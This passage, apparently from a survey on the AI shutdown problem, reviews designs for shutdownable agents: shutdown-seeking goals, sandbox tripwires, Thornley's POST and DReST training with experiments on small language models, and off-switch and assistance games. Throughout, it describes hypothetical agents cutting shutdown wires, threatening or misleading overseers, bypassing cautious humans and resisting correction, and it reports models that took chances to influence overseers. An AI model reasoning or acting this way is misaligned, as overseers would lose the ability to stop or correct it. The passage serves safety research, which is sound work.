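- Obedience: the agent, along with anything it has built, shuts down whenever the user asks. This has to be true even in situations where the user wouldn't in fact ask.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the user asks for shutdown whenever, given what the user can observe, letting it continue would be worse for the user on average.
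- Caution: shutting the agent down would leave the user, on average, no worse off than some neutral level.

An agent that meets this standard provably doesn't harm the user on average. If continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant user asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The user therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down wouldn't be harmful.

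Requiring caution closes a loophole. Without that requirement, an agent could take over the laboratory's refrigeration so that switching the agent off would ruin every sample. Even a fully informed user might then never ask it to stop.

Carey and Everitt contrast this standard with one that requires only the right result. They imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user's request, disobeys it, and still shuts down exactly when the user would really want it to. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would fail them. Obedience and vigilance protect the user against such a change, as long as the user stays vigilant afterwards.

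The standard still allows other kinds of manipulation. For example, an agent might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as they were better off overall.

It is also hard to build an agent that meets this definition. Carey and Everitt show that indifference is enough only under strong assumptions, including that indifference already makes users vigilant. They also describe an algorithm that treats all three parts of the definition as constraints, but vigilance and caution depend on what is actually good for the user. Designers who could specify that exactly could have the agent maximise it directly, and would have much less need for a shutdown button. The definition is therefore more useful for checking a design than for producing one. Carey and Everitt count Holtman's design as a form of utility indifference, and say that no algorithm so far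 meets all the criteria that Soares and colleagues set.

### An agent whose only goal is to be shut down

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's only final goal. An agent with free access to its shutdown button would press it at once and be useless, so its makers would put the button out of reach and offer to shut the agent down in exchange for work. For example, an agent given the task of discovering facts would do so because that was the easiest way to get shut down.

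An earlier version of this idea appears in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016), which finds that idealised agents' drive to preserve themselves depends on the range of their rewards. Designers could therefore make an agent prefer being off, for example by using the negative rewards that Gunter and colleagues mention. Once such an agent was competent enough, it would destroy itself instead of improving itself into a superintelligence.

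Goldstein and Robinson suggest using the goal of shutting down as a tripwire. Suppose the makers keep the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. An agent that learned to hack would open the safe and shut down, so it wouldn't need to use the skill against people. It also couldn't keep checking whether it had succeeded, as Bostrom's paperclip maker might, because it would know it hadn't shut down as long as it was thinking, and it couldn't check anything afterward.

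The obvious objection, which follows from the second theorem of Soares and colleagues, is that an agent unable to open the safe might threaten or hurt people until they switched it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this kind of failure is safe, because people can shut the agent down and design the next version's surroundings better. In their example, an agent supposed to make cute pictures of animals makes disturbing ones to get itself switched off.

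The agent's makers could also punish misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, reducing its computing power until the agent is almost off and cannot speed up the process. Suppose each day of delay makes shutdown worth 1% less to the agent. If it can finish its work in 30 days, honest work is worth 0.99³⁰ = 0.74, while a threat that gets it switched off tomorrow is worth 0.99. If the makers instead respond to threats with a slow shutdown that takes 100 days, a threat is worth 0.37, so the agent does the work.

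This answer is reasonable for an agent that shows people disturbing pictures, but weak for a superintelligence, whose first provocation could be a catastrophe. A slow shutdown also works only if people can reduce the agent's computing power before it carries out its threat. Goldstein and Robinson say that a decisive objection would have to show that nobody could design suitable surroundings, and they concede that there may be no way to do so for superintelligent agents. But overseers would need good evidence that the surroundings were suitable before they switched such an agent on.

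Training could go wrong too. An agent rewarded for pressing a shutdown button might come to value the pressing, and disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. An agent that regarded all its copies as parts of itself might try to destroy the world to make sure none survived. Even if training produced the intended goal, the agent might resist any attempt to replace that goal, so people could shut the agent down but not necessarily correct it.

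### Making shutdown easier for more dangerous agents

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses a version in which the agent's main goal is to shut down, and ordinary work is a secondary goal it pursues if it can't. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that limit what a program can reach. The outer sandbox is as strong as people can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability would let the agent escape it and reach a simple, fast shutdown button.

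For example, the makers could set up a public website and shut the agent down as soon as it caused a visit to the site. If the agent gained unrestricted internet access, it would visit the site. This also partly answers the objection about threats, because an agent able to frighten people into switching it off could probably get one of them to visit the site.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that nobody would ever build a dangerous AI if four things were true of every dangerous level of ability:

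1. Some lower level is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
2. People test an AI between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
3. That AI immediately escapes and presses the button.
4. People then stop building stronger AI.

The proof is simple, and Conitzer uses it mainly to show how much would have to go right. People would have to anticipate every dangerous ability, and the agent's abilities couldn't increase suddenly. The agent might also delay its shutdown, perhaps because earlier training had taught it to complete every task, including the secondary one. It might even keep running to help similar AIs shut down, reasoning that they would then probably do the same for it.

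The fourth assumption seems the least realistic. A company whose agent kept switching itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Each repetition would bring the company closer to building a dangerous agent that couldn't reach the button.

An agent might also work for years before it found a way to escape. By then, people could depend on it so heavily that its shutdown would itself be a disaster. Conitzer therefore recommends escape puzzles that an agent will either solve immediately or never solve.

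## Preferences that do not rank being shut down against continuing

The designs described so far all give shutdown a value and try to set that value correctly relative to the value of continuing. Another approach is to build an agent that doesn't rank the two. The case for this approach begins with two theorems by Thornley about what happens when an agent does rank them.

### From a preference to an action

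In the First Theorem, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose the fact-discovering agent thinks the button has a 0.3 probability of being pressed if the agent does nothing, 0.05 if it cuts the wire and 0.8 if it alarms its overseers. Its choice affects only these probabilities, so it loses no facts by interfering.

The theorem has six conditions:

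1. Option Set Independence, as in the theorem about patience: the other options available don't matter.
2. Backward Induction: the agent predicts what each action would lead to at the next step, and judges the action by that.
3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: if two histories differ only in whether the agent tried to interfere with the button, it finds them equally good.
4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability from one result to an equally good one makes a gamble neither better nor worse.
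5. Transitivity, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.
6. Better Chances: the agent prefers one result to another if and only if it also prefers a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will reliably try to cause one.

To see why, suppose the agent prefers carrying on to shutting down. Backward Induction implies that it sees each action as a gamble between those two results. It has no preference about the wire itself, so carrying on with a cut wire is as good as carrying on with an intact one. The three gambles therefore differ only in the chance of carrying on. That chance is 95% if the agent cuts the wire, 70% if it does nothing and 20% if it alarms its overseers. Better Chances implies that it prefers the 95% gamble, so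 it cuts the wire.

This resembles the resistance inequality with c set to zero, except that the agent only has to prefer one result to the other and doesn't need a utility function.

Designers might try to break the third condition by training the agent to dislike interfering. Thornley doubts they could be confident that this had worked. An agent that learned not to block people's way to the button might still build a decoy button or get another agent to do the blocking. Nobody understands trained systems well enough to tell a general aversion to interference from a set of specific ones. Other conditions are hard to give up without making the agent useless. For example, an agent that violated Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead.

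### Thirty-six pairs

The First Theorem gives no reason to expect interference from an agent that has no preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed. The Second Theorem shows that a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference if its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

A run is the agent's history up to the moment it shuts down. Suppose the fact-discovering agent could have a short run or a long one and find from 0 to 5 facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when comparing two runs of the same length. There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair a short run with a long run.

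Suppose the agent has no preference between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 3. By Completeness, it must be exactly indifferent between them. It prefers a long run with 4 facts to a long run with 3, so by Transitivity it also prefers the long run with 4 to the short run with 3. Similarly, it prefers the short run with 3 facts to a long run with 2. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. This means it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, and it must prefer either the short run or the long run in each of the other pairs, of which there are at least 30.

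The more finely the agent distinguishes between results, the smaller the share of pairs that match. If it could find anywhere from 0 to 100 facts, at most 101 of the 10,201 pairs could lack a preference, or about 1%. This counts possible pairs and doesn't show which ones an agent will face. But designers who wanted the agent not to care about its button would have to keep it facing one of the few matching pairs as its prospects changed. Utility indifference tries to do this by adjusting the reward for shutdown, which Thornley classes as a violation of Option Set Independence.

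### Giving up completeness

Without Completeness, an agent can lack a preference between two options and still not be indifferent between them. Decision theorists call this a preferential gap. If one option is slightly improved, an indifferent agent will then prefer it, whereas an agent with a preferential gap may still have no preference.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) gives the example of a customer who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. When the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, the customer still picks at random between that and pistachio, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to assign pistachio the same number as each kind of mint, but assign the two kinds of mint different numbers.

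Thornley proposes training agents to have such gaps between all runs of different lengths. The condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, and has two parts:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of runs of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two runs of different lengths.

"Preference" here refers to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

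An agent that satisfied POST would have no preference in any of the 36 pairs, or between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 3 million. People's preferential gaps aren't usually that large, and Thornley admits that adding raisins to the mint would make pistachio the preferred flavour. But if preferential gaps are possible at all, it is hard to see why their size should be limited.

POST is meant as a third line of defence, in case designers fail both to make an agent want what people want and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Those two aims depend on complicated human preferences. For example, designers have to distinguish an agent that resists an early shutdown by manipulating its user from one that avoids it by doing good work. POST doesn't depend on this distinction, and people can reward the agent accurately because they can easily observe how long a run lasts.

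### Choosing without comparing lengths

If an agent that satisfies POST knows exactly what each action leads to, it picks a run length at random and then takes the best run of that length. So if cutting the wire meant a longer run, the agent would sometimes cut it.

Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world is never certain when it will shut down. Whatever it does, every length has at least a small probability. The agent is therefore choosing between gambles over the same set of lengths, and it can compare the gambles one length at a time.

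Suppose the overseers may shut down the fact-discovering agent in June, and otherwise it runs until December. If the agent cuts the wire, it discovers 5 fewer facts early in the year.

| Action | Facts if it stops in June | Facts if it stops in December | Chance of stopping in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the wire alone | 20 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Cut the wire | 15 | 95 | 0.05 |

An agent that maximised the expected number of facts would cut the wire, since that gives it 91 facts on average instead of 76. An agent that satisfies POST compares 20 with 15 for a June run and 100 with 95 for a December run, so leaving the wire alone is better whichever month it stops. Cutting the wire would only give it a better chance of a December run, which it doesn't prefer to a June run, so it leaves the wire alone.

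This also requires assuming that an agent with no preference between some results won't give anything up to change their probabilities. For instance, someone who is happy to let a spinning wheel choose their ice cream wouldn't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Thornley shows that an agent of this kind never gives anything up merely to make one length of run more likely than another, a property called Neutrality.

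Unlike most other designs, this one can prevent resistance even when the agent would lose very little by resisting. In the resistance inequality, a superintelligence could make c tiny, and then even a small gap between U and P would be enough for it to resist. A neutral agent doesn't weigh c against that gap, so it wouldn't cut the wire if doing so lost even a thousandth of a fact in each column.

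Sometimes one action is better if the agent stops in June and another is better if it stops in December. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, under which the agent adds up the utilities for each length of time it might run and ignores how its actions affect the probabilities of those lengths. Suppose that building a microscope means the agent finds 5 fewer facts early in the year but 20 more in the autumn. With the microscope, it finds 15 facts by June or 115 by December, for a sum of 130. Without it, the agent finds 20 or 100, for a sum of 120. So the agent builds the microscope but doesn't cut the wire, whereas making it impatient would have ruled out both.

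Such an agent behaves like someone who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they will die. Such a person would still plan ahead, but might also be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that manages a user's money can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. Stealing will almost certainly get it shut down before it can make another $100, but it steals anyway, because for any given length of run, stealing leaves it with $1 more. People could then shut it down and retrain it to care about the law, which is a good response to a $2 theft but not to a reckless act that does irreversible harm.

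As with utility indifference, the agent may disable its button if doing so helps its work. If the wire blocked a cabinet containing ten more facts, cutting it would gain the agent 10 − 5 = 5 facts at either length. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that the agent is very unlikely to block them all by accident.

The case is more troubling if the agent treats its own survival as evidence. Suppose it thinks that if it cuts the wire and is still running in December, its overseers probably can't control it, and it will have found 110 facts. Cutting the wire then totals 15 + 110 = 125, against 120 for leaving it alone. Thornley expects such an agent to make only a feeble attempt, because surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of its power. Feeble attempts usually fail, but a superintelligence might succeed with very little effort.

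### Training agents to choose at random

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't encourage random choice, because in a standard Markov decision process some policy that involves no randomness is always among the best. The training method for POST, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories or DReST, changes this. The agent goes through the same small environment many times without remembering its earlier runs, and earns less for repeating a length. Its reward for collecting a coin of value c is

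λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where i is the number of the current run, k is how many lengths are available, a is how many earlier runs had the length the agent has now chosen, and m is the highest total coin value it could collect in a run of that length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two possible run lengths, and the agent's first two runs were both long. On the third run, (i − 1)/k is 1. Another long run multiplies the reward by 0.9^(2 − 1) = 0.9, while a short run multiplies it by 0.9^(0 − 1) ≈ 1.11. Alternating would work well, but the agent can't remember what it did last time, so the best it can do is choose at random. Dividing by m gives the best short run the same reward as the best long one, so the agent gets no extra reward for running longer.

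Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that the policies with the highest expected reward choose as randomly as possible between lengths and do as well as possible within each. The simple agents they trained in this way learned to do both.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried the method on neural networks that collected coins on grids of up to 5 × 5 squares. On one grid, a network could collect a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or first step on a button that delayed shutdown and then collect a coin worth 4. After training on 976 grids, the networks were tested on 200 with unfamiliar designs and scored for usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value a network collected, given how long it chose to run before shutdown. Neutrality measures how random that choice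 was. With two possible lengths, it is 1 if the network is equally likely to choose either and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

Networks trained on ordinary rewards with two standard algorithms scored 0.64 and 0.67 for usefulness and 0 for neutrality. Networks trained with DReST scored 0.74 for usefulness with both algorithms, and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice kept the networks from fitting the training grids too closely, which made them more useful on new grids. An agent that chose the same length 79% of the time would score about 0.75 for neutrality, so the networks' choices were less like a coin toss than the scores suggest.

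They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the task. They then gave it a chance to influence a human overseer, which would raise its expected reward but reduce oversight. A model trained on ordinary rewards took the chance in 91% of cases, compared with 47% for the model trained with DReST. That is a large drop, but a model that had only learned to choose at random would also take the chance around 50% of the time.

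A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* has a better test, using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Every outcome in the training questions was certain, and the models learned to choose the best short run and the best long run about equally often. The 500 test questions involved gambles like the one about the wire. A model could accept a lower score at every length in exchange for a better chance of a long run, which raised its expected score overall. Qwen's average probability of making this trade fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Both results are well below one half, so the models had learned more than to choose at random.

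This is decent evidence for the step from POST to Neutrality, because the training didn't include any gambles. But a model that independently made the trade with probability 0.30 at each opportunity would have a 97% chance of making it at least once in ten. A model that always took its most likely option would make the trade much less often, because after training, influencing shutdown was the most likely option on at most 1% of the questions. Llama's training also generalized too broadly, making it less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score at every length.

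These are small models answering multiple-choice questions. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that instilling POST robustly might be as hard as making an agent want what people want, in which case POST would be of little use as a backup.

POST also doesn't guarantee anything about the agents that a POST-satisfying agent builds. A reply in a discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that an agent would build helpers if that looked good enough at every length. The reply adds that exact copies would also satisfy POST, and that people would probably notice the helpers because the agent wouldn't give anything up to keep them secret.

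### What a shutdown request changes

Thorstad objects that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A request could change an artificial agent's preferences, as it does for Thorstad's dog. When the dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it prefers to eat it until Thorstad tells it to drop it, and then it prefers to drop it.

One reason is Thorstad's earlier point that a request is evidence of danger, which could make the agent prefer shutdown. This is compatible with the theorem, which implies that the agent would then help bring about the shutdown. The agent might also care about the request itself. If it respects people's wishes, it won't be indifferent between defying a request and honouring it, even if the two histories are otherwise the same, so the third condition fails.

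This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks the theorem shows that agents will resist, because the theorem leaves open which result an agent prefers. But an agent needn't wait for a request. It could cut the wire in January, or mislead its overseers so that they never see a reason to ask. An agent that already respected people's wishes presumably wouldn't do either, and Thorstad thinks anyone who expects agents to lack this respect needs to argue for that claim. POST is a safeguard in case agents do lack it, so its value depends partly on how likely that is.

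### What the agent gives up

Thorstad also argues that POST makes agents much less useful, and compares their reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Whether or not you go to jail, the argument goes, you will be better off having kept the money, so you should keep it. The argument fails because keeping the money makes jail more likely. Similarly, an agent that satisfies POST works out what is best for each length of run and ignores its ability to make the run longer.

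Suppose the more valuable coin on the grid were worth 1,000 instead of 4. An ordinary agent would always delay shutdown to get it. A perfectly neutral agent would take the coin worth 2 half the time, so it would collect 501 on average. It would still get the highest possible score for usefulness, because that score depends only on the coins available at the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues accept that this isn't usefulness in the ordinary sense.

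However, the agent chooses at random only when it knows exactly how long each run will be. When the lengths are uncertain, it can make long-term investments such as the microscope. It can also protect itself from accidents, because Thornley counts only a specific signal from the overseers as shutdown. A robot that satisfied POST could therefore still make an effort to avoid being hit by a car. When a longer run would be valuable, the overseers can allow it by not pressing the button.

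So the loss is probably smaller than the grid suggests, but some remains. An agent that ignores how its conduct affects its chance of shutdown will sometimes do things that make people switch it off, and they then lose the work it would have done. Cullen and colleagues have not yet measured how much useful work people would lose this way.

### Whether the gaps would last

An agent with preferential gaps may be open to a money pump. Suppose it is on course for a long run with 4 facts. It has no preference between that and a short run with 3 facts, so it might agree to swap. It also has no preference between the short run and a long run with 3 facts, so it might swap again. It would then have a long run with 3 facts instead of 4. An agent that foresaw this might complete its preferences to avoid the loss, and the Second Theorem would then apply to it.

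Thornley replies that the agent could instead make a plan and stick to it. For example, once it has turned down the long run with 4 facts, it could refuse any long run with fewer. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because the agent's preference between two options would then depend on past events. But designers only need an agent that can do this, even if it is irrational. In use, the agent would also choose only between gambles over the same lengths. Its preferences over those would be complete, so it would have few chances to lose anything through gaps in its preferences.

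These replies seem to answer the worry about money pumps. Further training looks like a bigger threat. If a company later rewarded the agent for the total number of facts it found, in situations where it could find more by running longer, the agent would learn to prefer long runs, even if nobody ever tried to exploit it.

### Whether such an agent has a goal

An agent that satisfies POST doesn't maximise expected utility over all possible gambles, because its preferences are incomplete. But when it chooses between gambles over the same lengths, it behaves like a maximiser that treats its chances of shutdown as fixed. It is therefore goal-directed, on the decision-theoretic definition, in the choices it would normally face, but not across every possible choice.

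It also has a goal in Dennett's sense, because if we assume that it wants to discover facts, we can predict that it will search good archives and build the microscope. Assuming that it wants to stay on wouldn't help us predict much. On a grid where it delays shutdown exactly half the time, MacDermott and colleagues' measure would give it a score of ln 0.5 − ln 0.5 = 0 for the goal of staying on.

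An agent that satisfies POST could also be goal-directed on the inside. It could search through thousands of plans for the one that yields the most facts, as long as it scores each plan separately for each length of run. The argument that it would resist shutdown also requires it to value what it would get by continuing more than what it would get by shutting down. This agent can care a great deal about facts without ranking those two results.

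## Agents that are unsure of their objective and defer to people

An agent that satisfies POST has no preference between shutting down and continuing, but like the other agents discussed so far, it treats its objective as known. Designers could instead tell an agent to do what its overseers want without specifying exactly what that is. If the overseers then try to shut it down, the agent has probably misjudged what they want, so it may have a good reason to let them.

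### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this idea as a game between a person and a robot. The robot wants whatever is best for the person, but isn't sure whether a certain action would be good for them. It has three options:

1. Act at once, for example by disabling its off switch and going ahead.
2. Switch itself off.
3. Tell the person what it intends to do and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

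Suppose the fact-discovering agent is considering an experiment that would destroy an old manuscript. It thinks there is a 60% chance that its overseers don't care about the manuscript, which would make the experiment worth 10 to them, and a 40% chance that they treasure it, which would make the experiment worth −20. Running the experiment at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits for the overseers to decide, and they judge correctly, they will allow the experiment when it is worth 10 and switch the agent off when it is worth −20. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the agent waits.

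The agent expects the overseers to press the button only if carrying on would be worth −20. In those cases U is lower than P, so the resistance inequality gives the agent no reason to prevent this press. The design relies on Thorstad's point that a shutdown request is evidence.

A press would have no such value if it carried no information about what the overseers wanted. If lightning were going to switch the agent off half the time, regardless of their wishes, waiting would be worth 0.5 × −2 = −1. The agent would then do better to switch itself off.

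Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Even if the agent were 90% sure that the overseers didn't care about the manuscript, waiting would be worth 9 and acting at once only 7.

The game is a simple case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which researchers now usually call an assistance game. As *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* explains, the person and the agent share a utility function, but only the person knows it. The agent has to learn it by watching and interacting with the person. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game and notes that the standard version of the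 problem doesn't include the option to defer.

### How reliable people have to be

Real overseers make mistakes. Suppose they make the wrong decision with probability e, whether the experiment is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e.

This is better than switching off as long as e is below about 0.43, so the agent will defer even to fairly unreliable overseers. But it becomes less tolerant of mistakes as it becomes more confident that the experiment is good:

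| Chance that the experiment is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is best if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 |

So the agent defers only while it is unsure and thinks that its overseers know something it doesn't. A superintelligence could learn a lot about what people want from their books, conversations and past decisions, while its overseers would still make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent that is certain what an action is worth will defer only if the person is sure to choose correctly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for several models of human error.

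An agent is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a superintelligence might come to see its overseers as similarly unfit to switch it off, whether or not they were.

The kind of mistake the person makes matters too. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) extend the analysis to any beliefs the agent might have and any pattern of human error. They find that the agent's choice depends only on the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the person decides correctly in each case.

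Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the experiment is good, so acting at once is worth 7. A cautious overseer never allows a bad experiment but wrongly stops 30% of good ones, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3. A careless overseer never stops a good experiment but wrongly allows 30% of bad ones, so waiting is worth 9 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 8.4. The agent therefore defers to the careless overseer and bypasses the cautious one, roughly the opposite of what people would want from a safety measure.

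Designers could try to keep the agent unsure by having it treat evidence about people's wishes as less reliable than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this strengthens the incentive to wait but makes the agent less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

Deferring also depends on the agent losing little by asking. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the original results depend on human feedback causing no loss, as Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022. When the agent is 99% sure, even a perfect overseer improves the result by only 0.2, so the agent would go ahead without asking if the delay lost more than that.

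### When people and the agent know different things

In the original game, the person knows everything the agent knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and find that an agent may bypass even a perfectly rational person whose interests it shares.

In their main example, an agent helps someone delete some files. The person's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the person knows which. The agent has some code that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the agent knows which. The table gives the value of running the code:

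| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the agent always waits. The person doesn't know which code it has, so the best they can do is refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. This gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Now suppose the agent runs old code at once and waits only when it has new code. The person makes the same decisions as before when asked, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, so the person is better off even though the agent bypasses them half the time.

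Deferring to a person never makes the result worse if that person knows everything the agent knows. But the agent never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows, and a superintelligence might come close to that.

Garber and colleagues show that giving people more information can make the agent defer less often. In a variation on the example, the agent always defers to the person when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When the person can see the whole number, the agent defers on one kind of code and runs the other at once. The person and the agent get better results overall, but the person has less control.

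If the agent can tell the person everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. This result is useful for simple agents, but a superintelligence might know far more than it could explain to anyone. Garber and colleagues also prove that allowing the agent a few more messages can make it defer less if it still can't communicate everything.

### Why deference isn't guaranteed

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives two reasons why an agent that is unsure of people's preferences might still not defer. The first is that it might not value learning about those preferences. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse, but his proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to hear evidence that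 could mislead it. Correct updating also takes too much computation to be practical in general, and an agent that knows it may update incorrectly can sometimes have reason to refuse free information.

The other reason is that people's answers may not reflect their preferences. Neth adapts an example of Russell's in which an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer is sure to be right. But she might be lying or deceiving herself, or Rob might mishear her. If the answer Rob hears is wrong with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob books without asking if e is above about 1.2%.

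Rob might still be willing to listen to Alice. If her answer is wrong 2% of the time, leaving the decision to her is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer while being free to ignore it is worth 40, because Rob will book the hotel whatever she says. An agent can therefore be willing to learn from its overseers without being willing to obey them.

Neth accepts that Rob is right not to defer to someone who is probably mistaken, if Rob's initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But designers make an agent uncertain to avoid having to specify people's preferences exactly, and specifying reasonable initial beliefs about those preferences may be just as hard.

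Neth is right that deference isn't guaranteed, but the 1.2% limit is so low partly because a bad hotel booking does little harm. Suppose the fact-discovering agent is 99% sure that an experiment is worth 10, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it would be a disaster worth −1,000. Acting at once is worth 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, and waiting for overseers who are wrong with probability e is worth 9.9 − 19.9e, so the agent will defer even to overseers who are wrong almost half the time. An agent that takes the risk of disaster seriously can therefore be both confident and deferential. This doesn't help if the agent's initial beliefs rule the disaster out, or if people would consider the outcome a disaster but the agent wouldn't.

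### Mistakes in how the agent learns

Soares and colleagues had already objected in 2015 that being unsure of its objective doesn't make an agent willing to let people correct how it learns that objective. Suppose designers tell an agent to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction, and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent would have a reason to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but also to resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt that it should drug them.

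*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single wrong sign in a program can have this effect. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 to a person and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which it is and advises the agent. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers typed a plus where they meant a minus, so that the agent believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person advises. In 5% of cases the person therefore loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so they would be better off without the agent.

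Giving the person a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects to do more good by ignoring it. The theorem about deference assumes that the agent's beliefs about people's preferences are correct given its evidence, and here they aren't.

Carey also considers a remedy by Milli and colleagues, in which the agent obeys every order for a trial period and keeps obeying if it failed to predict those orders well. This catches some faults but not all. Suppose an agent's model doesn't distinguish between shutting down and pausing, and the agent always pauses when it means to do either. If people keep telling it to shut down, it will rate its predictions as perfect, and after the trial period it will keep pausing.

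Results improve if the agent must obey the shutdown command whatever it believes. The person can then ask for the safe action and shut the agent down if it chooses the risky one, which gives an average value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the faulty agent will bypass the command if it can, and Carey finds that utility indifference doesn't reliably prevent this.

Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module whose code people can check thoroughly, so that it works even if the rest of the agent has serious errors. The agent should have no reason to remove the module and a slight reason to keep it. This is sensible, but giving an agent a reason to keep it is very close to the original problem.

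### When the agent has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the agent's only source of information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because an agent with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

Suppose the fact-discovering agent's overseers are wrong 5% of the time, so waiting for them to decide about the manuscript is worth 6 − 0.7 = 5.3. The agent could instead disable the button and read their old letters until it was certain how they felt about it. If doing this lost the agent 0.5, the plan would be worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, and the agent would prefer it to waiting.

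Researchers call this difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, which it doesn't yet know. When people try to shut it down, it finds out that they like red, kills them all and makes red paperclips. The agent was unsure of its objective and wanted to learn from people, but it was unsure only about the colour.

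In an exchange included in the article with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, one of Soares's co-authors on *Corrigibility*, Russell objects that an agent could end up certain of such a terrible objective only if its designers had given zero probability to every objective except paperclips in various colours. He argues that an agent with broader initial beliefs would be cautious, ask permission and keep learning. Even if those beliefs excluded people's true preferences, they might include something only 0.1% worse, and people would probably still be far better off than without the agent.

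Yudkowsky replies that an agent can stop deferring while it is still uncertain, if it expects that further evidence won't be worth collecting. It can also foresee this point and protect itself now so that it can act later. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write down to lead to an objective very far from what they value.

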